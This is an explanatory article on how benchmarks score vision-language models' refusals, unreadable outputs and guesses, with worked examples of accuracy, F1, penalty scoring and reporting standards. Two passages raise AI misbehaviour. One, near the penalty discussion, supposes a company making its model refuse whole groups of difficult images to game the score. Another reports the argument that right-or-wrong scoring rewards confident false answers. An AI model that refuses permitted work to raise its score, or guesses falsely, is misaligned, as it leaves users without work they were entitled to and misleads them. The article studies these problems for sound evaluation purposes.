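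Even a blank image can make a model more likely to refuse. In September 2026, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reported that attaching a plain white image to harmless requests raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 40.0% to 74.1%. An ordinary photograph raised it to 77.6%. In most of the models tested, neutral text of about the same length as the image didn't have the same effect.

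Whether a blank image makes refusals more or less likely depends on the model. The researchers tested 17 open models in 22 settings, with reasoning on or off where possible. The blank image made models more likely to refuse in 10 settings and less likely in 7, and had no clear effect in 5. With its reasoning off, for example, MiMo-VL-7B-RL refused 43.6% of the harmless requests without an image and 20.2% with one.

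These results apply only indirectly to image classification. The researchers chose requests that sound risky, such as creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, and none of the requests mentioned an image. Questions about what a photograph shows rarely sound dangerous, so models should usually refuse them much less often. Every request in a classification test also includes an image, so the results already include any effect of having one present. The study did not test commercial services, whose own filters may cause more refusals.

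The finding means that a model's refusal rate on text alone is a poor guide to its refusal rate in an image test. It also complicates comparisons of the same questions with and without their images, like the one in *JMed48k*, because removing an image takes away the information in it but may also change how often the model refuses. Replacing the image with a blank one removes the information but keeps an image in the request, so comparing all three versions could help separate the two effects.

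## Unreadable output from recent models

Current models still produce answers that a program cannot parse, for example because a bracket is missing or the answer stops halfway. These failures are usually accidental, whereas refusals often reflect a company's policy. In November 2026, *WorldPhy* reported that its program could read 74.7% of the responses from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but only 12.8% of those from Qwen3.8-27B, a new open model from Alibaba.

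### Seven judgements in one response

The benchmark concerns world models, which generate video of what happens next in a scene, in this case a robot following an instruction such as putting an apple in a bowl. The researchers tested how well eight general-purpose multimodal models could grade these videos, giving them 200 videos in each of three runs. For each video, a model received the starting image, up to 128 frames and the instruction.

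The model then had to make seven yes-or-no judgements. Six concern physical plausibility, such as whether objects multiply, pass through each other or hover without support. The seventh is whether the video follows the instruction. The model had to return one JSON object containing, for each judgement, a reason of up to 45 words and then a score of 1 (satisfied) or 0 (violated). If the program can't parse the object, all seven judgements count as invalid.

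Human annotators had made the same 1,400 judgements, labelling 790 "satisfied" and 610 "violated". The table compares the models' judgements with these labels. WorldPhyReward is the researchers' own model.

| Model | Readable responses | Strict accuracy | Answered-only accuracy (calculated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPhyReward | 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.7% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
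| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 61.4% | 62.2% | 73.7% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 97.7% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.7% | 48.1% | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.8% | 6.8% | 53.2% | 16.1% |

Strict accuracy can't exceed the share of readable responses, because an unreadable response never counts as correct. Qwen3.8 could therefore have scored at most 12.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 48.1%, below the 50% expected from random guesses in valid JSON, but 64.4% of its readable judgements were correct. Among the eight general-purpose models, it ranks seventh by strict accuracy and third by accuracy on readable judgements.

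The worst-case bounds are 48.1% to 73.4% for Opus 5.5 and 6.8% to 94.0% for Qwen3.8. The range for Qwen3.8 is too wide to show much about how well it can judge the videos. Its accuracy on readable answers was unimpressive, since always answering "satisfied" would score 56.4% on the full test, but only 77 of its 600 responses were readable.

### Possible causes

*WorldPhy* doesn't explain the failures. In three runs of 200 responses each, the program could read 23, 27 and 27 of Qwen3.8's responses and 144, 154 and 150 of Opus 5.5's. Such steady rates suggest a systematic problem. Seed2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, had 13 of its 14 failures in the first run, which looks more like a temporary fault.

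Qwen3.8 may have run out of tokens. According to the model page from Alibaba's Qwen team, it reasons before answering by default, at the highest of three effort levels. The team recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning in demanding agent tasks. The researchers limited WorldPhyReward to 1,024 tokens with reasoning switched off, but give no limit for the general-purpose models. If Qwen3.8 had the same limit with reasoning on, many responses would have ended before the JSON was complete.

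This explanation is unconfirmed. Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size and also ran on the researchers' own computers, had no unreadable responses, so the explanation holds only if the two models differed in their settings or in the length of their reasoning. The stop code of each response would show whether the response had reached the limit.

Poor vision is a less likely cause. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-27B on every image benchmark with reported scores for both models. On RealWorldQA, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.9% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.1%.

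### Why F1 and accuracy disagree

The table's last column uses F1, a common measure for yes-or-no tests, with "satisfied" as the positive label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "satisfied" answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive items that the model labels "satisfied"). TP and TN are correct answers on positive and negative items, FP is a wrong "satisfied", and FN is a wrong "violated". There are N items, with u₁ non-answers on positive items and u₀ on negative ones.

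Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + u₁)

Accuracy counts every non-answer as wrong. F1 counts a non-answer on a positive item as a miss, but its formula doesn't include u₀, so a non-answer on a negative item doesn't lower F1.

Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative items. A model gives 100 non-answers and gets everything else right.

| Non-answers fall on | TP | TN | u₁ | Accuracy | F1 |
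|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 positive and 50 negative items | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100/150 = 0.67 |
| All 100 negative items | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 200/200 = 1.00 |
| All 100 positive items | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0/100 = 0 |

The model fails on half of the test in every row, but its F1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The choice of positive label is also a convention, and the last two rows would swap F1 scores if the tester had made "violated" the positive label.

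Under this rule, unreadable output can even raise a model's F1. A model that answers "satisfied" to all 200 items has 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67. If its 100 wrong answers became unreadable, its accuracy would stay the same but its F1 would rise to 1.00. A stricter version of F1 could count each non-answer on a negative item as a wrong "satisfied". The F1 in the first row would then fall to 0.50 and the F1 in the second to 0.67.

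The extreme cases are unlikely in *WorldPhy*, because an unreadable response usually removes both positive and negative items. If c is the share of readable responses and the failures affect both kinds of item equally, F1 can be at most 2c/(1 + c). This is 23% for Qwen3.8 and 85% for Opus 5.5, while their accuracy can be at most 12.8% and 74.7%. Unreadable output therefore lowers F1 less than it lowers accuracy. Under the same assumption, the published figures imply that Opus 5.5 had an F1 of about 75% on its readable responses, close to GPT-6 Astra's 76.1%.

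F1 also overstates the performance of models that answer "satisfied" too often. A model that always gave that answer would score 72.1%, higher than four of the eight general-purpose models.

### Conclusions that hold under both rules

In the chart study by Verma and colleagues, a valid response had to match one of the options exactly or contain a single number. LLaVA-1.6 had the lowest share of valid responses (32%) and MatCha the highest (83%), although MatCha is about a hundred times smaller. The table compares the main results under both counting rules.

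| Result | Invalid responses left out | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on five of the six tests | GPT-4V | GPT-4V |
| Best model on CALVI, the test with misleading charts | Pix2Struct | GPT-4V |
| GPT-4V's gap to people on GGR, a short test of graph reading | 56 points | 58 points |
| Its gap on VLAT, a longer test with 12 chart types | 12 points | 12 points |
| Its gap on HOLF-Multi, a test with generated charts | 7 points | 14 points |
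| Its gap on ChartQA, with charts from the web | 6 points | 26 points |
| Model with the most human-like errors | GPT-4V on three tests, others on three | GPT-4V on all six |

Three conclusions hold under both rules. GPT-4V was the strongest model overall. People did better than the best model on four of the six tests, by more than chance would explain. Two groups of people also got the same questions wrong much more consistently than any model and a group of people did.

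On ChartQA, chance could explain the smaller of GPT-4V's two gaps but not the larger. The choice of rule also affects which model looks most useful for studying human thinking, which was the purpose of the research. These models are too old for their scores to be much of a guide to current systems.

The paper is unclear about the average effect of the rule. Its figures show that leaving out invalid responses raised accuracy by about 4 points on tests with numerical answers and 12 on multiple-choice tests, but in the text, the multiple-choice gain is described as the smaller one.

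### The model's failure or the test's

Whether an unreadable response should count against the model depends partly on whether it contains an answer. One task in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese text-only benchmark of recruitment tasks, requires a verdict and an explanation in JSON, and an unreadable response gets no points for the verdict. The scoring program could parse only 34.2% of MiniMax-M3's 872 responses. When the researchers searched the raw text instead, they found exactly one verdict in every response, and 70.1% of the verdicts were right.

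The counterargument is that following a format is a useful skill, and other models managed it. In *WorldPhy*, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.6 also produced readable output every time. WorldPhyReward did too, but its training included the exact field names and punctuation of the required JSON, which gave it an advantage unrelated to judging videos.

A cut-off response is different because it may contain no answer at all. The failure is due to the limit if the tester set it too low for a model that reasons at length, and to the model if it had ample room but never finished.

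Testers also disagree on whether to leave such responses out. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, was 74% accurate on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. That figure covers only the 167 of 500 questions that got a readable answer. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, accuracy would be about 25%, half of what guessing would achieve. *IRON-Meme* (2026), a benchmark about characters in internet memes, scores unreadable output as an empty prediction. The open model Molmo produced unreadable output in 52.7% of its responses at the first of three steps.

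Readable output doesn't guarantee an answer. In *IRON-Meme*, one Qwen model copied placeholder names such as "IDENTITY_1" from the prompt instead of replacing them with the characters' names, an error that a count of parse failures would not include.

### Structured output

One remedy is for the software to block any token that would break the required format, as with the class-name trie described earlier. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested this on five small text models. Between 79% and 93% of their outputs had the right structure without the restriction, and all of them did with it. The restriction can correct a missing field or a number wrongly put in quotation marks, but not errors of meaning, such as leaving out a step that the instructions require.

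Valid structure is also a poor sign of correct content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best one filled in only 67.2% of the values correctly from images, compared with 83.0% from text. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) calls such mistakes silent errors because the answer is well formed, so the program receiving it cannot detect that it is wrong.

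Forcing Qwen3.8 to use a fixed format would replace its unreadable responses with readable answers, but the accuracy of those answers is unknown. If every response finished within the token limit and the recovered answers were as accurate as the ones already readable, the model's accuracy would rise from 6.8% to 53.2%. That is still lower than the 56.4% achieved by always answering "satisfied".

The restriction may also make some answers worse. A 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, cited in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, found that forcing a model to answer in JSON lowered its accuracy on reasoning tasks. In image classification, *You May Speak Freely* found that letting a model answer freely and then match its answer to a class was more accurate than restricting its output, with every prompt wording tested. In one example, the restricted model called an ivory gull a "crested auklet", which is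 a valid class name but not a gull. The ImageNet test by Kisel and colleagues had a similar result. Models had higher coverage but lower accuracy when they had to answer with class numbers.

A better prompt can sometimes achieve more than restricting a model's output. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured how often models gave a correct answer in a usable format on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4o scored 0% with two ordinary prompts and 95.2% with an automatically improved one. For the small models in the study, restricted output took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a simple prompt and was less accurate than the improved prompt. But the delay depends on the software. In the test of five small models, one common tool slowed generation by only 9% to 13% on four of them, not counting the time needed to prepare each format.

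### Extraction by a second model

Another remedy is to leave the response unchanged and use a second model to read it. That model can extract the answer for the program to score, or it can judge the response directly.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, compares a text-pattern search, a judge model and human readers on the same answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

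| Model | Pattern search | Judge model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Gemma scores one point higher than Qwen with the search but five points lower with human grading. The search missed some of Qwen's correct answers because models format their answers differently, such as in bold type or in a box. The judge's scores were within one point of the human ones.

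The largest comparison is by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked 36 text models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then scored 15 tasks with a pattern search. They compared the results with those of a large judge model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. They also distinguished between losses from failing to find an answer and losses in comparing it with the reference answer.

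| Model and task | Change in accuracy with pattern search | Due to parse failures | Due to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, maths | −30.4 points | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 points | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 points | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Llama's low score comes almost entirely from parse failures. More than 60% of its maths responses had the wrong format, which lowered its accuracy by 29 points, so somewhat under half of the unreadable answers were correct.

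Scoring can be unsound even when a high share of output is readable. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had almost perfect coverage but still lost more than 20 points. The program found their answers but failed to match many correct ones, often because they contained extra words. As a result, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models on multiple-choice tasks.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small judge with 210 million parameters, which can run on a laptop. On a set of harder maths problems, it agreed with the large judge 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the pattern search.

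Neither kind of second model can recover an answer from a response that doesn't contain one. Verma and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the answers in their chart study, and at least 17% of every model's responses were still invalid. An extraction model therefore needs a way to report that it found no answer.

### Longer token limits

Raising the limit on output length is the obvious remedy for responses that stop too early. *templar* (2026), a system for creating radiology report templates, examined 409 raw outputs from models running on local computers. A strict parser rejected 28.1% of them, mostly because they were cut off. The parser's error messages did not reliably identify the cause. For example, when a model stopped writing one JSON object and started another in the middle of a sentence, the message reported an invalid character.

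Removing the token limit from the request doesn't always prevent answers from being cut off. The researchers also tried five models from ByteDance's Seed family without setting a limit, and four were still cut off after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens.

Cutting off responses can greatly lower accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 1,319 GSM8K problems with a limit of 512 tokens. The model got 99.0% of the problems right when it finished its response and 31.8% when it didn't. It got some right without finishing because the researchers could extract partial answers from the unfinished reasoning. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the unfinished responses contained an answer.

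The 99.0% doesn't show what the model would score without an output limit, because easy problems need less reasoning and the model is more likely to finish them. As the limit rises, the model finishes harder problems too, so answered-only accuracy could fall while strict accuracy rises.

For images, *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the accuracy of one open model on the college-level questions of MMMU at five limits.

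| Token limit | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

Without reasoning, the same model scored 68.9%. A tester would therefore conclude that reasoning makes the model worse if the limit were 1,024 tokens, but better if it were 4,000. The report does not give the number of unfinished responses, so the gain of 14.4 points could come from more complete answers, better reasoning or both.

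*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of diagram questions, found that open models could handle questions with larger answers when they had a higher token limit, partly because more of their responses finished. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, at a high reasoning level, the researchers had to rerun 23% of the requests with images to get a response.

More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, even when the model produces an answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested two recent open models with between 0 and 4,096 tokens for reasoning about three-dimensional objects. Their average accuracy at counting colours rose from 49.0% with no reasoning to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens. Their accuracy on questions about volume fell from 37.4% to 20.7% with 1,024 tokens and didn't recover with more. The researchers conclude that extra reasoning doesn't reliably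 correct a wrong impression of the scene.

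## What a fair comparison reports

Readers can recalculate a score under another counting rule only if the tester publishes enough detail, and studies differ greatly in how much they disclose. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures that start out as blurred and colourless as a newborn's view and sharpen during training. They compared these classifiers with three multimodal models on 6,874 pictures of scenes that contain a hidden shape, such as a teapot. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) gave text models 1,118 maths questions twice, once as usual and once without the correct option but with "ABSTAIN" allowed as an answer. The table sets these two studies beside two earlier examples.

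| | *JMed48k* | Ramachandran and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Kim and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for non-answers | All wrong | None in the main text | None in the main text or methods | Unreadable answers wrong in the usual test, left out of abstention rates |
| Prompt on uncertainty | Silent | Not in the main text | Guess, and never mention it | Abstain if no option is correct |
| Choice of prompt | Same for all models | Best of several for each model | Same for all models | Same for all models |
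| Attempts | Retry policy recorded for each model | Not in the main text | One, no retries | Three separate runs |
| Non-answers counted by kind | Refusals, for two models | Not in the main text | Not in the main text or methods | Yes |

*JMed48k* has the clearest rule. It also lists, in order, the seven steps its program uses to read an answer, and it uses no judge model. Yet one table, which combines questions with and without images, departs from the rule. DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, so it could not take the 2,579 questions with images. Its scores in this table are identical to its text-only scores, so the image questions must have been left out. It ranks first there among seven open general-purpose models, with an average of 83.1%. If the image questions counted as wrong, like other missing responses, its average would be about 69.0% and it would rank sixth.

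The prompt that Lu and colleagues used tells the model to guess if uncertain and "Never apologise or mention uncertainty". This treats multimodal models like conventional classifiers, which can't decline to answer. But it hides how often a model was unsure, and it can't stop a company's filter from blocking a request. Their main result for hidden shapes is still fairly safe. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 21.2% of the shapes and their best classifier found 36.2%. Non-answers could account for that gap only if Gemini gave them on at least 15% of the pictures and would have been right about every one.

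Their other main measure, shape bias, is more vulnerable to refused and unmatched answers. It uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. The calculation leaves out all other responses, including refusals. A model that named the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 10 and neither in 60 would have a shape bias of 75%.

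Ramachandran and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model on a small validation set, separate from the test images. This makes a model less likely to lose points because of how the prompt is worded. However, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the chosen prompt improved recognition or only reduced the number of unmatched answers.

With Kim and Jung's separate counts, we can answer such questions. On the usual questions, GPT-5 scored 98.3% and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 96.2%. But 3.1% of Gemini's responses were unreadable, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's, so about four fifths of Gemini's errors were format failures. On readable answers alone, Gemini scored slightly higher, at 99.3% compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.

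Kim and Jung found that, with the correct option removed, the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of its readable responses, the second-highest rate of nine models. But only 76.9% of its responses were readable, so it abstained in about 68% of all its responses, which would rank seventh. They warn readers to take its unreadable responses into account.

### What forced guesses showed

*JMed48k* uses the forced guesses described earlier to test whether refusals concealed knowledge. GPT-5 guessed correctly 25.0% of the time and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, against about 20% by chance, and the paper concludes that the refusals reflected real uncertainty and not excessive caution about safety. The results mostly support this, although the two models together did somewhat better than chance would explain, so they had a little information about the answers.

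The published rates also show why testers should report counts. The paper describes the rates as accuracy on the questions that received a readable guess, 250 for GPT-5 and 475 for GPT-5 mini. But no whole number of correct answers gives 25.0% of 250 or 24.5% of 475. The percentages fit 65 correct answers out of 260 and 119 out of 486, where 260 and 486 are the total numbers of refused questions. On readable guesses alone, the rates would be 26.0% and 25.1%. The difference is harmless here, but it would matter in a test with more unreadable output.

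Updating the parser also raised the combined refusal count for the two models from 746 to 813.

On a subset of 121 questions with the images removed, about 22% of Gemma 4's outputs contained no prediction, and about another 22% contained a short phrase in Japanese such as "cannot determine without image". The researchers didn't estimate its refusal rate on the other questions, so they made no correction for refusals. Their main rule counts these refusals as wrong, which lowers Gemma's accuracy without images. Its apparent gain of 14.7 points from images may therefore be too high, as GPT-5's was under the same rule.

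### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Guessing never lowers a model's score under strict accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, because some guesses are right and the wrong ones score the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence, since developers tune their models to do well on such tests. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models for expressing uncertainty, and don't think that adding special tests for false statements will solve the problem.

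Benchmarks commonly mark answers only right or wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones that do, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, comes closest to giving credit for admitting uncertainty, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" scores lower than a fair reply with minor false statements.

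Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would add almost nothing to a model's accuracy, but a model can usually use the picture to guess better than chance. In the ImageNet test by Kisel and colleagues, remapping gave the original label for 19% to 35% of out-of-list answers. Model A gave 700 correct and 300 wrong answers, while model B gave 660 correct answers, 140 wrong ones and 200 non-answers. If model B guessed on those 200 images and got 35% right, its accuracy would rise to 73.0%, above model A's 70.0%.

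### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The simplest remedy is to give each response one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, uses this scheme. A then has 700 correct, 300 incorrect and 0 not attempted, and B has 660 correct, 140 incorrect and 200 not attempted. Readers can calculate strict accuracy, answered-only accuracy and the worst-case bounds from these counts, without accepting the tester's view of which measure matters most.

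Three grades are too few to explain a result, though. "Not attempted" suggests that the model declined to answer, which is misleading if the response was only missing a bracket or a filter blocked the photograph. An image test should therefore divide this grade by cause. The tester also needs a written rule for responses that both refuse and answer.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Testers who want a single score can subtract something for each wrong answer and nothing for a non-answer. Kim and Jung trace this kind of scoring to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. If W is the number of wrong answers and λ is the penalty, the score is:

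score = (C − λW)/N

The penalty λ is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. An answer with probability p of being right gains p points and loses λ(1 − p) points on average, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A scores (700 − 300λ)/1,000 and B scores (660 − 140λ)/1,000, so they tie at λ = 0.25.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
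|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict accuracy) | 0% | 70.0% | 66.0% | A |
| 0.25 | 20% | 62.5% | 62.5% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 33% | 55.0% | 59.0% | B |
| 1 | 50% | 40.0% | 52.0% | B |
| 3 | 75% | −20.0% | 24.0% | B |

The choice of λ can determine which model ranks first. One way to set it is to compare the harm of a wrong label with the benefit of a correct one. If a correct label saves a museum cataloguer one minute, λ is 0.25 when a wrong label wastes 15 seconds and 3 when it wastes three minutes. The right λ will differ between users, so a public ranking should report the value at which models tie and let readers judge whether their own is higher or lower.

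In a multiple-choice test, the tester can instead set λ so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. With k options, this requires λ = 1/(k − 1), or one third for four options. This choice ranks models exactly as random fallback does on average, because:

(C + U/k)/N = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × (C − W/(k − 1))/N

B leads by this measure with four options, 61.3% to 60.0%. The measure's advantage over random fallback is that the score doesn't vary between draws. However, it only offsets blind guesses, so a model that can rule out one option still gains by guessing.

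A model can also raise its score by refusing more often. Suppose B would get 40% of its 200 missing images right. Answering them would bring it to 740 correct and 260 wrong answers, and with λ = 1 its score would fall from 52.0% to 48.0%. Refusing is the better choice if a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good. But if the tester has set λ too high, the museum needlessly loses 80 correct labels. A company could exploit such a penalty by making its model refuse whole groups of difficult images. With λ = 3, a model that refused everything would score zero and beat A.

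Accidental failures also escape the penalty. In the *WorldPhy* test of video judgements, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked seventh of eight general-purpose models by strict accuracy. With λ = 1 it would rank fourth, because it would lose no points for its unreadable responses, while the other models would lose points for their readable mistakes. A tester who wants to reward only caution could penalize unreadable responses too.

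It is also unfair to tell a model to guess, as Lu and colleagues' prompt did, and then penalise its guesses. The prompt has to include the scoring rule, but that may not be enough. Kim and Jung told models that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0, which is the same as λ = 0.25. They also tried penalties of half a point and two points. The table shows how often models still chose an option after the correct one was removed, on questions they had answered correctly in all three earlier runs.

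| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, but not told that all options may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, while one plain sentence about what to do if no option was correct had a large effect. Even the highest penalty was mild enough to make answering worthwhile at 33% confidence, so the experiment can't show how models respond to severe penalties. Kim and Jung cite another 2026 study, RiskEval, which found that models often fail to abstain even when high penalties make abstaining the better choice. A tester who wants to allow abstention should therefore tell the model so directly and specify the exact word to use.

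### Error at each level of coverage

With an error–coverage curve, the tester doesn't have to choose one penalty. The tester needs a confidence value for every answer, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate for the top 10%, 20% and so on. The curves for the two models might pass through the points below. The figures for 50% coverage are invented, and the one for A at 80% assumes, as in the earlier example, that A's 200 least confident answers include half of its errors.

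| Share of images labelled | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 30.0% | No data |

The comparison at 80% is fairer than comparing A's 30.0% with B's 17.5%, because it lets both models leave out 200 images. The curve also prevents a model from gaining by abstaining more. Choe and colleagues compared two versions of one classifier that differed only in how confident they had to be before answering. Those versions would be two points on the same curve.

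Confidence values can be hard to get. Open models provide token probabilities, but companies may not release them for their own models. A tester can ask a model how confident it is or repeat each question and measure how often the answers agree, but these methods may rank the same answers differently. Refusals have no confidence value, so B's curve stops at 80% coverage and doesn't show how B would do on the remaining images. The low-coverage end of a curve is also unreliable in a small test. At 5% coverage, a test of 1,000 images leaves 50 answers, and a single mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points.

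### The minimum report

None of these scores suits every reader, but a short list of results lets readers calculate the one they need.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Non-answers by kind | A refusal, a synonym and a missing bracket have different causes and remedies |
| Strict and answered-only accuracy | One measures how many images get a correct label, the other how far to trust a label |
| Worst-case bounds | They show how much depends on assumptions about the missing answers |
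| Results on images that all models answered | Models may skip images of different difficulty |
| Prompt and retry policy | Either can change the number of non-answers, and a second attempt can reverse a ranking |
| Parser accuracy on a hand-checked sample | A parser can discard correct answers or accept wrong ones |
| Confidence intervals on paired differences | A small lead may be chance |
| Raw outputs | Others can apply a different rule or a better parser |

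A fair comparison should report the exact prompt wording, the class list, the number of images per request, the token limit and the model version. It should also report which failures trigger a retry, and the number of non-answers both after the first attempt and after all retries.

Kim and Jung scored the same responses with a strict parser, which accepted only the exact format requested, and a more tolerant one. GPT-4.1 mini scored 70.9% with the strict parser and 95.3% with the tolerant one, while GPT-5 nano scored 94.1% with both. The choice of parser therefore changed which model ranked higher.

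A tester can measure parser errors by having a person read a random sample of responses without seeing the parser's verdicts. The sample has to include accepted answers as well as rejected ones, because a parser can also extract the wrong class. It must also be large enough to give a precise error rate, since A's strict lead over B is only 4 points. If the parser is right on 97 of 100 responses, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. If it makes no mistakes on 300, the rate is probably below 1%. When a model has only 200 non-answers, as B does, a person can read them all.

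Anyone can repeat these checks if testers publish the raw outputs. Testers may have good reasons not to publish the photographs, such as patients' privacy, but they can often publish each response with its image number and stop code. Published answers may end up in the training data of later models, so some testers may prefer to share them only with researchers who ask.

### Paired differences

Two models tested on the same photographs tend to get the same ones wrong, so a confidence interval for the difference between their scores is usually too wide if it is calculated as if the scores came from separate tests. A paired interval uses only the images on which one model is right and the other isn't. Suppose the 800 images that both A and B answered divide as follows.

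| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 540 | 60 |
| A wrong | 120 | 80 |

Let b be the number of images that only B gets right, c the number that only A gets right, and n the total. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Here b is 120 and c is 60, so B leads by 7.5 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 10.7. For strict accuracy on all 1,000 images, A also gets credit for the 100 images it got right and B didn't answer, so c rises to 160. A then leads by 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.3. If we treated the models as having taken separate tests, the interval would be −0.1 to 8.1, which wrongly suggests that A's lead could easily be chance.

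Both leads are larger than chance would readily explain, yet they favour different models, so confidence intervals can't settle which counting rule to use.

### A specimen for the two models

The example below applies the list to A and B. Its breakdown of non-answers, settings and hand-check results are invented.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct / wrong / non-answers | 700 / 300 / 0 | 660 / 140 / 200 |
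| Refusals | 0 | 70 |
| Statements of uncertainty | 0 | 20 |
| Hedged answers | 0 | 25 |
| Out-of-list answers | 0 | 50 |
| Parse failures | 0 | 20 |
| Empty or cut-off output | 0 | 15 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Worst-case bounds | 70.0% | 66.0% to 86.0% |
| Accuracy on the 800 images both answered | 75.0% | 82.5% |
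| Strict difference, with 95% interval | A ahead by 4.0 points (0.7 to 7.3) | |
| Difference on shared images, with 95% interval | B ahead by 7.5 points (4.3 to 10.7) | |
| Penalty at which the models tie | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.25 |
| Prompt | Full class list, one image per request, no option to decline | Same |
| Attempts | One, repeated only after network faults | Same |
| Parser correct on hand-checked responses | 300 of 300 | 298 of 300 |
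| Raw outputs | Published | Published |

Researchers can use the breakdown to decide what to try next. Remapping might recover many of B's 50 out-of-list answers, and a higher token limit might recover some of the 15 empty or cut-off ones. Neither would help with the 70 refusals. If these changes gave B 40 more correct answers, its strict accuracy would equal A's.

With more than two models, the images that all of them answered may be too few to be useful. The tester can then compare the models in pairs and report how many images both models in each pair answered. These figures take little extra work because, apart from the settings and the hand check, they all come from one file that lists each image, its reference label, the response, the kind of non-answer if any, and the class the program assigned.
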